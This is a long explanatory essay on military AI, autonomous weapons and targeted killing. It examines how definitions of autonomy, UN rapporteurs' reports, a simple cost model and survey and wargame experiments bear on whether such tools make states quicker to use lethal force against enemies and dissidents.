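# Military AI, targeted killing and the repression of dissidents: do autonomous tools make state violence easier?

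## What is the concern, and what do the terms mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, including a lot of routine work such as logistics and paperwork. A smaller share involves choosing whom to kill. Software searches surveillance data for people who fit a pattern and recommends them as targets, and some weapons can find and attack a target with no further human decision. Lawyers, UN officials and human rights groups worry about how governments will use these tools away from the battlefield, against people they want to get rid of.

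Critics fear that governments lose a reason to hold back from violence, and so turn to it more readily, when machines can do the work of agents, soldiers and police. A state that wants to kill a particular person abroad has usually needed agents or soldiers near the victim, and the other country can shoot them, arrest them or put them on trial. An armed drone removes that risk. At home, a government that wants to crush a protest movement or hunt its opponents needs police and soldiers who will do it, and they sometimes refuse or change sides, which machines don't do. The foreign and domestic concerns overlap when a government goes after its own critics in exile, which researchers call transnational repression.

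Two UN special rapporteurs on extrajudicial executions shaped much of the current concern. The rapporteur is an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings by states. Philip Alston held the post from 2004 to 2010, and Christof Heyns from 2010 to 2016.

### The weapons, and where the human stands

A targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a person it selected in advance and does not hold in custody. The definition excludes the execution of prisoners and cases where a soldier shoots back at a stranger. It covers killing by any means, including poison, whether or not the killing is lawful.

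People often confuse three technologies that can be used in targeted killings. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft with weapons that a human operator fires from a distance. An AI targeting system is software that analyses data and recommends people, places or objects to attack, leaving approval to a human. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A single operation can use more than one of these technologies. For example, software might propose a name, an officer might approve it, and a drone crew might then fire the missile.

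Weapons are usually classified by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until a person acts. One example is the strike in Yemen on 3 November 2002, when a Predator drone fired a missile at a car and killed Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda leader allegedly responsible for the bombing of the American warship USS Cole. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of rapporteurs' writings, describes it as the first credibly reported drone killing by the CIA.

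With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. For example, the Phalanx gun on a US Navy cruiser automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles, and a sailor can do no more than intervene in time. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene. After its crew launches it, Israel's Harpy, a "fire-and-forget" weapon, searches for a radar transmitter and destroys the one it finds.

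*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) listed the Phalanx and the Harpy, neither of which targets people, among the systems then in use. It also listed one that could target people, Samsung Techwin's guard robots in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which detect targets by infrared. Humans operated the robots, but there was also an "automatic mode", so changing a setting could take the human out of the loop without any change of hardware.

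The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is unclear. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies the Phalanx gun as "out of the loop" because no human can monitor and react at anything like its speed. Heyns had earlier made the more general point that a supervisor has little practical power to override a machine that decides in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor may not be able to see. The US Defense Department avoids the problem by defining a supervised weapon as autonomous so long as it can select and engage targets without further operator input. Lundgren and Wood quote the full definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

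Under this classification, an AI targeting system always has a human in the loop, because a person approves the strike. The label depends only on who releases the weapon, so it doesn't show who found the target or whether the person who approved it had anything to go on besides the software's recommendation.

### Why the definitions stay in dispute

Lundgren and Wood call the American definition the "standard view" and note that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch share its main idea, but they think it is too broad for most purposes. It covers landmines, and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. A loose reading might even include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Stricter definitions, by contrast, are too narrow. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able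 to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A claim that autonomous weapons do or do not exist is therefore of little use without a definition. For example, Heyns wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but a few lines later described the Harpy as an autonomous weapon system.

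On 4 September 2026, government experts adopted a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. They were meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum where states discuss these weapons and decide by consensus. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. It is not binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the talks that followed in November ended without a firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

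The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system depends on what a system can do, as the lawyer Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). This matters for targeted killing because, in a modern network, one sensor may spot a candidate target, an analytical program may process the data, and a weapon somewhere else may use the result. Read literally, the definition could make the program a component of an autonomous weapon merely because it can supply data to one. Only a human approval then separates an AI targeting system from an autonomous weapon, and a government could remove that step without changing the software that picks the targets.

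The other feature concerns who chose the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished targets that the personnel have determined, such as an enemy formation, from a class of targets from which the system selects. A system that selects from a class fits the description. It is unclear whether the description also covers a drone sent alone to find and kill one named man, because officials chose him but the drone identifies the face in front of its camera as his. If the chair's distinction excludes such a drone, the agreed wording does not cover a weapon that seems close to ideal for assassination.

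### Two bodies of law

Whether a state may lawfully kill someone depends heavily on whether the killing takes place inside an armed conflict. Humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, permits attacks on fighters and limits harm to civilians. Human rights law binds states at all times and, outside armed conflict, allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Alston's test for such force, as South-North Development Monitor summarises it, is that the killing must be required to protect life and there must be no other way, such as capture, to prevent the threat. A police officer who shoots a gunman to save a hostage can meet this test, but an operation that officials planned for the purpose of killing someone cannot.

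Suppose the military commander of an armed group is asleep in a farmhouse. If his group is fighting an armed conflict with the state, the state may kill him, provided it takes precautions to protect civilians and the expected harm to them is not excessive relative to the military advantage. If there is no armed conflict, the state has to try to arrest him, and a missile strike is almost certainly unlawful. Humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, also tolerates some unintended civilian deaths, whereas Alston held that under human rights law the drone killing of anyone besides the target is an arbitrary deprivation of life.

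A government that wants to kill its enemies therefore has a strong motive to say that it is at war with them. But in a second report of 2013, on drones, which *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints in part, Heyns described human rights law as the default. A state that wants to use the more permissive rules of war has to show that the conditions for them hold. In a conflict with an armed group, the group must be organised, with something like a command structure, and the violence must be more intense than riots or sporadic attacks. Heyns thought isolated drone strikes would rarely reach that intensity by themselves. Demonstrations and dissent fall far short of it, so human rights law governs what a state may do to demonstrators and dissidents.

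The United States disputed part of this scheme. In correspondence about the killing of Haitham al-Yemeni, it argued that humanitarian law displaces human rights law during armed conflict, and that states may decide for themselves whether an incident falls within the rapporteur's mandate. Alston replied in a 2006 letter, which appears in *Unlawful Killings during Armed Conflict*, by citing rulings of the International Court of Justice. The court had held that human rights treaties continue to apply in war, although humanitarian law determines whether a killing in combat is arbitrary. The court's wording favors Alston's position. The American claim about who decides matters more in practice, because a state that may classify its own killings can choose to apply the looser rules.

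### From Alston to Heyns

The UN first questioned drone killings after the Yemen strike. Later that month Asma Jahangir, Alston's predecessor, asked the US government how the strike was consistent with international law, and the correspondence continued for years.

In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* of May 2010, Alston wrote that policies of targeted killing had blurred and expanded the boundaries of the law. He wrote that a missile fired from a drone is no different in law from one fired from a helicopter or a bullet fired by a soldier. His "greater concern" was that, because drones let a state kill without risk to its own forces, officials will be tempted to interpret the legal limits on who may be killed, and when, too broadly. Lawyers can stretch terms such as "combatant" or "direct participation in hostilities", so Alston asked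 states to apply the same criteria whatever weapon they use.

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had already defended the Obama administration's practice, calling its procedures for identifying lawful targets "extremely robust" and saying that advanced technology had made targeting more precise. Alston replied that this amounted to "You've got to trust us," according to Global Issues' *U.N. Expert Calls On U.S. To Halt CIA Targeted Killings* (2010). The available figures did little to settle the dispute. Reports put the number of CIA drone strikes at more than 120, which Alston could not verify, and estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan ranged from about 20, according to anonymous American officials, to many hundreds. Inter Press Service quoted Alston's report on a "strongly asserted but ill-defined license to kill without accountability".

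Alston's argument is plausible, but the American record doesn't prove it. By his own account, the United States reportedly adopted its secret policy of targeted killing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before the first known CIA drone killing. Officials may have loosened their reading of the law because they were frightened and angry, and then chosen the weapon that suited it. A weaker and probably safer claim is that drones could have kept the policy going for longer, and in more countries, than commandos would have.

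In August 2010 Alston asked the UN General Assembly to give urgent attention to military robots, and he wanted states to consider how the technology could improve compliance with the law as well as threaten it. Heyns took up the subject in his April 2013 report, calling the technology "lethal autonomous robotics". Governments able to build such weapons said they had no plans to use them, but Heyns was not reassured. He recalled that states had also first used aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance, then dropped their scruples once arming them offered an advantage.

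Heyns predicted from the experience with drones that states would seek to use autonomous weapons for targeted killing, because they offer both precision and reach. Unlike a remotely piloted drone, a weapon that selects its own target can go where there is no communication link. Heyns added that because such weapons keep a state's own people out of danger, they may lower the threshold for force, meaning how strong a government's reasons must be before it uses violence.

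The report then warned that states could use autonomous weapons at home to suppress "domestic enemies" and demonstrations, terrorise the population at large and fight "wars" on drugs. Heyns cited another writer's remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. This part of the report is short and cites no cases, which is reasonable for 2013, whereas the discussion of use abroad could already cite a decade of drone strikes. Later that year, Heyns added that some states might want armed drones for border patrols and crowd control.

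In 2016 Heyns warned that other UN bodies that discuss weapons do not play the same role for domestic policing, so there would be a "clear protection gap" unless the Human Rights Council took the matter up. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people risk being used in law enforcement, where they would likely be incompatible with human rights law.

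### What the concern does not claim

The concern applies even without fully autonomous weapons. Alston was writing about aircraft controlled by humans, and his argument holds even if the technology only keeps the killer safe. An AI targeting system can also save much of the labour of finding people. Autonomy would extend both effects, but a government can get much of each while a person still approves every strike.

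The concern would remain even if the machines made no mistakes. Heyns conceded that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or spite. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once to stay alive, while a robot can move closer and wait for the other side to fire first. It can also leave a digital trail for investigators. These advantages do little to protect someone on a government's target list. A weapon that correctly identifies an exiled journalist every time and harms nobody else in the street is a better tool for assassination than an inaccurate one, and it kills fewer bystanders, whose deaths might provoke protest. Errors are a separate and serious problem, especially false positives, in which software flags people who do not belong to the targeted group.

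Heyns also objected that it may be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even an enemy soldier and even if machines would save lives on average. He thought that this objection, if correct, would override all other considerations. The concern that autonomous tools make state violence easier does not depend on it, because someone who sees nothing wrong in principle with a machine choosing targets can still ask which governments will own the machines and whom they will use them against.

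## Why might autonomous weapons make governments quicker to kill?

In *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), the philosopher Peter Asaro considered how robot soldiers might affect a country's decision to fight. He feared that they would "make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war" (quoted in Blanchard and Taddeo, *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, 2022). According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, the paper concluded that robot soldiers are neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable. Heyns cited the paper in 2013 and extended the worry from war to any lethal force by a state. Neither Asaro nor Heyns knew of a case in which such a machine had killed anyone, but autonomous drones have since killed soldiers in Ukraine, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

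The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Using force costs something to the people who order it.
2. Autonomous tools reduce that cost.
3. Governments use force more readily when it costs them less.
4. Governments with autonomous tools will therefore use force in some cases where they would otherwise have held back.

The argument concerns what a government itself stands to lose by using force. Deaths on the other side count only if someone makes the government face consequences for them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Blanchard and Taddeo also discuss, called the "body-bag count" one of the greatest inhibitors of military action, referring to deaths among a country's own soldiers.

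### What holds governments back

The most obvious restraint on governments is the risk of casualties among their own troops. *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019), from the American think tank FPRI, observes that every decision to put troops in harm's way has political consequences. Heyns thought that if these consequences became small enough, the public might disengage and leave the use of force to officials as a largely financial or diplomatic matter. He quoted an earlier warning, in a report by the UN Secretary-General, that states could wage war "without the constraint of their people's response to loss of human life".

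Using force also takes staff and money. Heyns noted that uncrewed systems let fewer people do more, and hardware prices have fallen. The manufacturer of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed combat aircraft that can fly alongside crewed jets, has claimed that it can build several hundred a year at $2–5 million each. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Valkyrie would be cheaper than the older Reaper drone, and even than some missiles.

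Most people are also reluctant to kill, and Heyns listed this reluctance alongside the fear of dying and of losing loved ones. He thought that physical and psychological distance could weaken all three until the side with the robots no longer noticed them. Finally, governments that kill risk exposure and blame. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that having fewer people on the battlefield makes it harder for journalists and civilian overseers to see what happened there, and easier to hide war crimes.

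Remotely piloted drones already keep their crews safe, so autonomy mainly saves labour. It also removes the reluctance of the crew member who has to fire. AI targeting systems save analysts' time, and Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the result is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

### A simple model

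Suppose a government carries out an operation whenever the benefit it expects outweighs the total drawbacks for itself. It is considering 100 operations, whose expected benefits range evenly from 0 to 100. If the drawbacks of each operation amount to 80 on the same scale, the government carries out only the 20 most valuable. If new weapons reduce the drawbacks to 40, it carries out 60.

Suppose also that the new weapons are more precise, so that an operation kills five people where it used to kill ten. Total deaths still rise, from 200 to 300. They would fall only if each operation killed fewer than 3.3 people on average, which is the old total of 200 divided by the 60 operations.

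Officials in this invented country could truthfully announce that they had halved deaths per operation. The new weapons save 100 lives in the 20 operations that would have happened anyway. But the government also carries out 40 operations it would previously have dropped, and those kill 200 people.

The totals also don't show who dies. Suppose four of the original ten deaths in each attack were the state's own soldiers, and none of the later five are. Deaths among everyone else then rise from 120 to 300. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that autonomous weapons are justified so long as they lead to fewer deaths than human soldiers would. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) also defends the weapons, but holds that they must redistribute risk fairly and that a lower death toll isn't decisive by itself. A government that spares its own soldiers but launches three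 times as many attacks on other people would have trouble meeting that standard.

The rarer operations were before, the larger the proportional increase when their cost falls. A fall in cost from 95 to 55 raises the number of operations ninefold, from 5 to 45, while an equal fall from 40 to zero raises it only from 60 to 100. If governments behave roughly this way, the biggest proportional change should come in the kinds of violence they now mostly avoid because the cost is too high, plausibly including assassination abroad.

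The result assumes that benefits are evenly spread, and a different spread could change it completely. If no operation had a benefit between 40 and 80, halving the cost from 80 to 40 would not make any more operations worthwhile. So the argument also requires that there are people whom governments would like to kill and leave alone only because of the cost.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They assume, optimistically by their own account, that autonomous weapons will cause no more civilian deaths than conventional war does. Even then, they argue, deaths from more frequent conflicts could outweigh the lives saved in each one. The problem gets worse as the weapons improve, so engineers can't fix it with better software.

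Blanchard and Taddeo doubt that anyone can calculate whether autonomous weapons would increase the total harm from real wars. That would require estimating how the length and severity of each future war affects the next, and there is no rule for doing so. They also object that people who predict more wars treat war as a fixed thing, when new weapons change what war is.

Nobody can calculate the real equivalent of 3.3 deaths, and the model shows only that the total could rise or fall. The changing nature of war is, if anything, a reason to put the argument more broadly. When a government uses a drone to kill one man in a country it isn't fighting, the killing may not count as starting a war, so a tally of wars would miss it. It is safer to ask how often governments use lethal force.

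### Do the costs stay low?

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) starts from a standard theory of why wars happen. Fighting is wasteful, so rivals would do better to agree at the outset on whatever settlement the war would produce. They sometimes fight anyway because they disagree about who would win and how much each side would endure, and because both have reasons to bluff. Fighting can resolve the disagreement, partly through the suffering it causes.

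A state that risks only machines shows little about how much it is willing to suffer. A weaker opponent may suspect that the state doesn't care much, and hold out. Gartzke therefore expects conflicts to become more frequent but less decisive when states risk fewer soldiers, and he thinks governments with such weapons will need less political support before they start fighting. In the model, the 60 operations may also last longer than the 20 did.

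Gartzke adds, however, that an opponent who can't reach any soldiers will look for other targets, and civilians are the obvious choice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise expect weaker states to turn to terrorism and assassination. Gartzke concludes that wars that begin without losses tend not to stay that way. A far-sighted government would take likely reprisals into account, and might hold back.

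This restraint is probably weak in the cases that matter most here. Reprisals may come years later, when other politicians are in office, and they fall on the public more than on the officials who gave the order. An exiled journalist has no armed movement to take revenge. A government that kills one faces mostly legal and diplomatic consequences, which depend on whether anyone can prove it was responsible.

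Global Security Review predicts that as casualties fall, political debate will shift from dead soldiers to lost hardware, debt and whether factories can replace what the army uses up. That seems likely in a long war, but a single missile strike won't strain a country's industrial base. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) disputes that machines can replace people in a major war. It argues that in a fight for survival between technological equals, each side escalates until only large numbers of humans can decide the outcome. If that is right, the argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force applies mainly to limited force against weaker opponents, which includes targeted killing.

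Losing machines instead of people can also help keep the peace. When an enemy shoots down a drone, no pilot dies, so leaders may find it easier not to retaliate. A government might therefore use force more often while fewer of its clashes grow into wars. The simple model leaves out this possibility because it treats every operation as separate.

### Does the argument rule out every safer weapon?

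Heyns himself set out an objection to the argument that autonomous weapons should be rejected because they lower the risks and harms of using force. Guided bombs and body armour do the same, so by that reasoning states should also refuse any technology that makes war less brutal, and should perhaps prefer weapons that kill more people. Since that is absurd, the objection goes, something must be wrong with the argument. Heyns cited the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman for the point that the argument would make drones and high-altitude bombing equally suspect. The philosopher Bradley Strawser, quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), regards drones as one more step in a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

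Heyns replied that reducing the risk to soldiers is fundamentally different from eliminating it. He questioned whether a conflict is still war, rather than one-sided killing, when one side faces no danger and bears only an economic cost. In his view, autonomous weapons take the problems of drones and high-altitude strikes to their extreme.

This reply doesn't really answer the objection. Whether killing without risk counts as war is a serious question, and it may affect which rules should apply. But the threshold argument is about how often governments will kill, and in the model, cutting a cost from 5 to zero has no more effect than cutting it from 45 to 40. In real politics the final drop to zero may matter more, since a single dead soldier can cause an uproar that no number of broken machines would. Even so, remotely piloted drones already put their crews in almost no danger when Heyns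 wrote, so his distinction does little to separate autonomous weapons from those drones.

The argument applies to every safer weapon, but it doesn't condemn them all. Suppose a guided bomb cuts deaths per operation from ten to seven, but lowers the burden of an operation on the government only from 80 to 75, because most of that burden remains. The government now carries out 25 operations instead of 20, and total deaths fall from 200 to 175. The bomb passes the test that the machines in the earlier example failed. The objection to autonomous weapons is that they may cut casualties, labour, reluctance and exposure all at once. This objection is a matter of degree, and it would weaken if states found ways to restore some of those burdens.

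### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

Strawser directly challenges this concern in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to unnecessary lethal danger. So if a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, and as fairly to everyone else, the state has a duty to send the drone. Most people accept this reasoning for bomb disposal, where it would be wrong to send a person if a robot could do the work equally well.

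The threshold argument seems to favor keeping soldiers in danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that major powers keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, partly because the prospect of casualties restrains leaders from starting wars. A soldier's mother could fairly ask why her son should be put in danger to restrain politicians. Supporters of the argument should be uncomfortable that this recommendation comes close to using soldiers as hostages for their government's good conduct.

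Strawser's duty applies only if the goal is good, though. As The Brooklyn Rail (2016) observes, the obligation to remove soldiers from danger is much less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. A state has no duty to find a safer way of murdering a dissident. Strawser's principle also has little bearing on the threshold argument, which is about which goals governments will pursue once doing so is easy. One can consistently hold that a state should use drones in an operation that is already justified and that buying a large fleet of them will tempt it into operations that aren't.

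The principle also supports autonomy much less than it supports remote control. An officer at a console on another continent is already safe, so letting the machine choose the target makes the officer no safer. An autonomous weapon may react faster or keep working when communications are jammed, which might save nearby soldiers in a battle. But in a planned strike on one person, far from any of the state's own troops, it is hard to see whom autonomy would protect.

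Rules could also restrain governments without endangering soldiers, if governments obeyed them. A legislature could demand a vote before each campaign, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues want detailed public reports on where states deploy autonomous weapons and with what results.

### What would have happened without the drone?

Officials often defend drone strikes by comparing them with a ground invasion, which would kill far more people. Heyns said this was "in many cases" a false choice. If there isn't enough support for an invasion, the real alternative to a drone strike may be no force at all.

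Much of the disagreement about drones is about this comparison. In the worked example, a strike saves five lives if it replaces an older kind of attack, but leads to five more deaths if the government would otherwise have done nothing. An observer on the ground couldn't tell which had happened by counting the bodies, because that depends on what the government would have done with different weapons.

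In targeted killing, drones may also replace arrests. Heyns suggested that states' wish to avoid the complexities of capture may partly explain the rise of uncrewed systems. Someone has to capture the target, and the state then has to hold him, give him a lawyer and eventually try him. Outside armed conflict, a strike that replaces a feasible arrest is unlawful, however few bystanders it kills.

Some of the additional uses of force might be justified. The Brooklyn Rail mentions killing people who are about to carry out ethnic cleansing or a major terrorist attack. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the repression of Kosovo's Albanians, mostly from high altitude and without losing anyone in combat. Its leaders had been very reluctant to send ground troops. If the intervention was right, a low-risk method of fighting may have made a good decision possible. In the worked example,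 the 40 extra operations would have to prevent 100 deaths, an average of 2.5 each, to bring the net total back to its starting level.

It's not obvious that autonomous weapons would make governments quicker to kill. If they make operations easier, the extra operations would be ones the government valued less, since it hadn't thought them worth doing before. But a government's priorities are not the same as moral importance, and a selfish state may rescue foreigners only when it is easy. In a campaign of targeted killing, however, the extra targets are more likely to be minor figures, and the evidence against them is probably weaker.

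Blanchard and Taddeo make a related point about last resort, the principle that a state may go to war only after it has seriously considered other means. Cheap weapons don't alter this duty, and a war that breaches it is unjust whatever the soldiers or robots cost. They say that whether leaders will respect the principle is an empirical question. The central claim of the threshold argument is a prediction about how politicians behave, so the argument doesn't prove that the weapons are wrong in themselves.

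### A model with an opponent

The simple model has a single decision-maker whose victims never respond. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses game theory to describe a confrontation between major powers over a third country, so each side has to consider what the other will do. According to the dissertation, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting.

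Only one of these reduces the money and soldiers a government expects to lose by attacking. The others raise the expected benefit, which has the same effect on the decision. If a prize is worth 100 and the chance of winning it is 50%, the expected benefit is 50, so a government that expects losses worth 60 will not attack. Better weapons that raise the chance to 70% would raise the expected benefit to 70 and make it attack, even if they saved no money or soldiers.

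The dissertation found that none of the three effects is guaranteed, but that each would marginally increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force against a third country. It advises the United States to develop technology that improves its own chances in war and makes mobilisation cheaper, so that rivals believe it would intervene. On this view, making it easier for the defender to use force can deter an attack. A confrontation between great powers has a defender, but a dissident living abroad generally doesn't have one unless the host country is willing to confront the government that wants the dissident dead.

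The study also examined public opinion in Russia, and the result fits poorly with Asaro's fear about unwilling nations. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support for military intervention in the scenario, while moral arguments had the most influence. Russians may have thought less about casualties than proponents of the threshold argument suppose, or may not have believed that robots would keep their soldiers safe. A government could still find robots tempting because they save money or improve its chances of winning, even if they don't increase public support.

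## Does the evidence show that safer force is used more often?

The threshold argument predicts how governments will behave, but nobody can rerun a crisis with different weapons to test it. Most researchers use survey experiments instead. They write a short account of a planned attack, change one detail, such as the weapon, and give each version to a different group of people picked at random. If the groups answer differently, the detail is probably the reason.

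Much of this work compares remotely piloted drones with soldiers or crewed aircraft, and it usually surveys ordinary Americans. Their answers show how much public support a government could expect for an attack, but that is only one of the things that restrain it.

### Drones, aircraft and ground troops

In June 2014, while the United States was debating whether to attack the Islamic State, 56% of Americans in one poll favored drone strikes against the group and 43% favored strikes by crewed aircraft. In September, 39% favored sending ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, give such figures limited weight because they depend on how the question is worded. In thirteen polls from 2012 and 2013, support for drone strikes on suspected terrorists ranged from 53% to 83%. Polls also can't show why people favor drones, which could be because no pilot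 dies or because they think drones are more accurate.

In their first experiment, Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being the Secretary of Defense and choose between two proposed attacks. A computer randomly set six features of each proposal: the weapon, the target, the chance of success, the risk to civilians, the purpose, and the opinion of allies or international bodies. Each person made five choices, which gave 10,000 descriptions of attacks. With that much random variation, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

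Walsh and Schulzke found that people were less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than one by drones. There was no statistically significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft, which counts against the view that drones in particular have changed the politics of force. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that people consider a jet safe enough when the enemy can't shoot it down. But the same respondents rated strikes by crewed aircraft as considerably riskier for American personnel than drone strikes. They apparently noticed the extra risk to the pilot but mostly disregarded it when choosing.

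The gap in support between drone attacks and attacks with ground troops was moderate, about as large as the gap between attacks meant to fight terrorism and attacks meant to restrain an aggressive state. A good chance of success and a high risk to civilians both affected support more. Republicans supported attacks more than Democrats did, with average ratings of 4.7 and 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but supporters of both parties preferred drones to troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that the choice of weapon would be decisive only where opinion is closely divided. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, even though it required a large army.

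In another experiment, each person read one version of a mock news story about a US plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Support was again higher for drones than for ground troops, though the difference was fairly small. Readers of the drone version expected fewer American casualties, but the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians. Soldiers' safety therefore seems to explain the extra support better than faith in drones' precision does. The drone version explicitly stated that no American would be at risk, which may have influenced readers' answers. Walsh and Schulzke respond that the first experiment gave much the same result without mentioning American casualties.

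### Does safety make people reckless?

The Secretary of Defense experiment has a weakness as a test of the threshold argument. Respondents had to pick one of two attacks, so their choices show only which weapon they prefer once an attack is going ahead. Someone could always prefer drones to paratroopers without being any more willing to go to war.

Walsh and Schulzke recognised this and designed a further experiment to test for moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone or something else bears the losses. They suspected that people might support a drone strike even when it was likely to fail, or when a peaceful alternative was available, because no Americans would die if it failed. The results didn't support this, as respondents remained hesitant about military action even when drones were available.

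This is the most direct test of the argument on members of the public, and its results went against the strong version, in which safe weapons stop people caring whether force is necessary. The Yemen experiment is still consistent with a weaker version, because support for an attack was somewhat higher when drones carried it out.

A government that boasts about the precision of its weapons may face more public disapproval when an attack kills civilians, provided the public finds out who was killed. Walsh and Schulzke led some people to expect few civilian deaths from an attack and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to everyone. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret, sympathised more with the victims' families and were less satisfied with the attack. The effect was weaker when a crewed aircraft did the bombing. In a separate experiment, support fell when an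 attack endangered civilians unnecessarily, and it fell further when readers learned that the attack broke international law. The drop persisted even when the target group directly threatened the United States.

### The weather experiments

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that the earlier experiments had overstated the effect of drones. Leaders normally choose a weapon to suit the conflict, and may send drones where ground troops would be in particular danger. Readers told that the United States is sending drones can therefore guess at facts the story leaves out. Readers told about paratroopers may guess differently, perhaps picturing a larger operation or the start of a long occupation. The two groups would then be judging different conflicts, so comparing their answers wouldn't isolate the effect of the weapon.

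The researchers ran three new experiments using a story in which the weather determined whether the government used drones or ground troops. The choice therefore gave participants no information about how dangerous the enemy was or how badly the government wanted to win. With this explanation, support for military action did not differ between drones and ground troops.

When people had good reason to think that the conflict was the same, replacing soldiers with machines didn't raise support. This is a serious problem for the idea that the public backs drone strikes because they spare soldiers. According to the threshold argument, support should have risen, because the same conflict becomes more attractive once machines replace soldiers.

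The result is weaker evidence against the prediction about politics. Outside an experiment, nobody tells voters that the weather determined which weapon was used. If they hear about drones and assume that the operation is small and contained, they may support it more readily, and a government can take advantage of that whether or not they are right. Other weapons might create the same impression, though, including cruise missiles, which armed forces had long before they had armed drones.

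### When the enemy shoots down a drone

Drones may also change what happens after the first clash. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had 28 people with military experience play seven games about a crisis between two invented countries, one of them an American ally. The other country shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Teams of three to five people had thirty minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise identical.

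All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes in retaliation. None of the four drone teams did, although some of them also worried about looking weak. The drone teams' proposals included condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions, moving later flights away from the border and escorting the next drone with fighter jets.

Seven games are too few for much statistical confidence. Still, if three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed games is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with military officers, which supported the same conclusion.

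There are real cases like this too. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

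*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports a 2016 survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, about several steps in a dispute over territory. Half of the respondents answered questions about drones and the other half about crewed aircraft. The sample of the American public was only 259 people, recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The table shows the share who approved of each action.

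| Action | If drones were involved | If crewed aircraft were involved |
|---|---|---|
| Send one's own aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing them | 52% | 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the enemy's next military plane | 23% | 64% |

So people were more willing to send drones and to shoot at them, but much less willing to retaliate for losing one. If these percentages were the chances that governments would act the same way, 100 disputes would lead to about 37 shootdowns and 9 retaliations with drones, and about 19 shootdowns and 12 retaliations with crewed aircraft. The share of respondents who approve of an action isn't the probability that a government will take it, but the example shows how drones could make shootdowns about twice as common and still lead to fewer retaliations.

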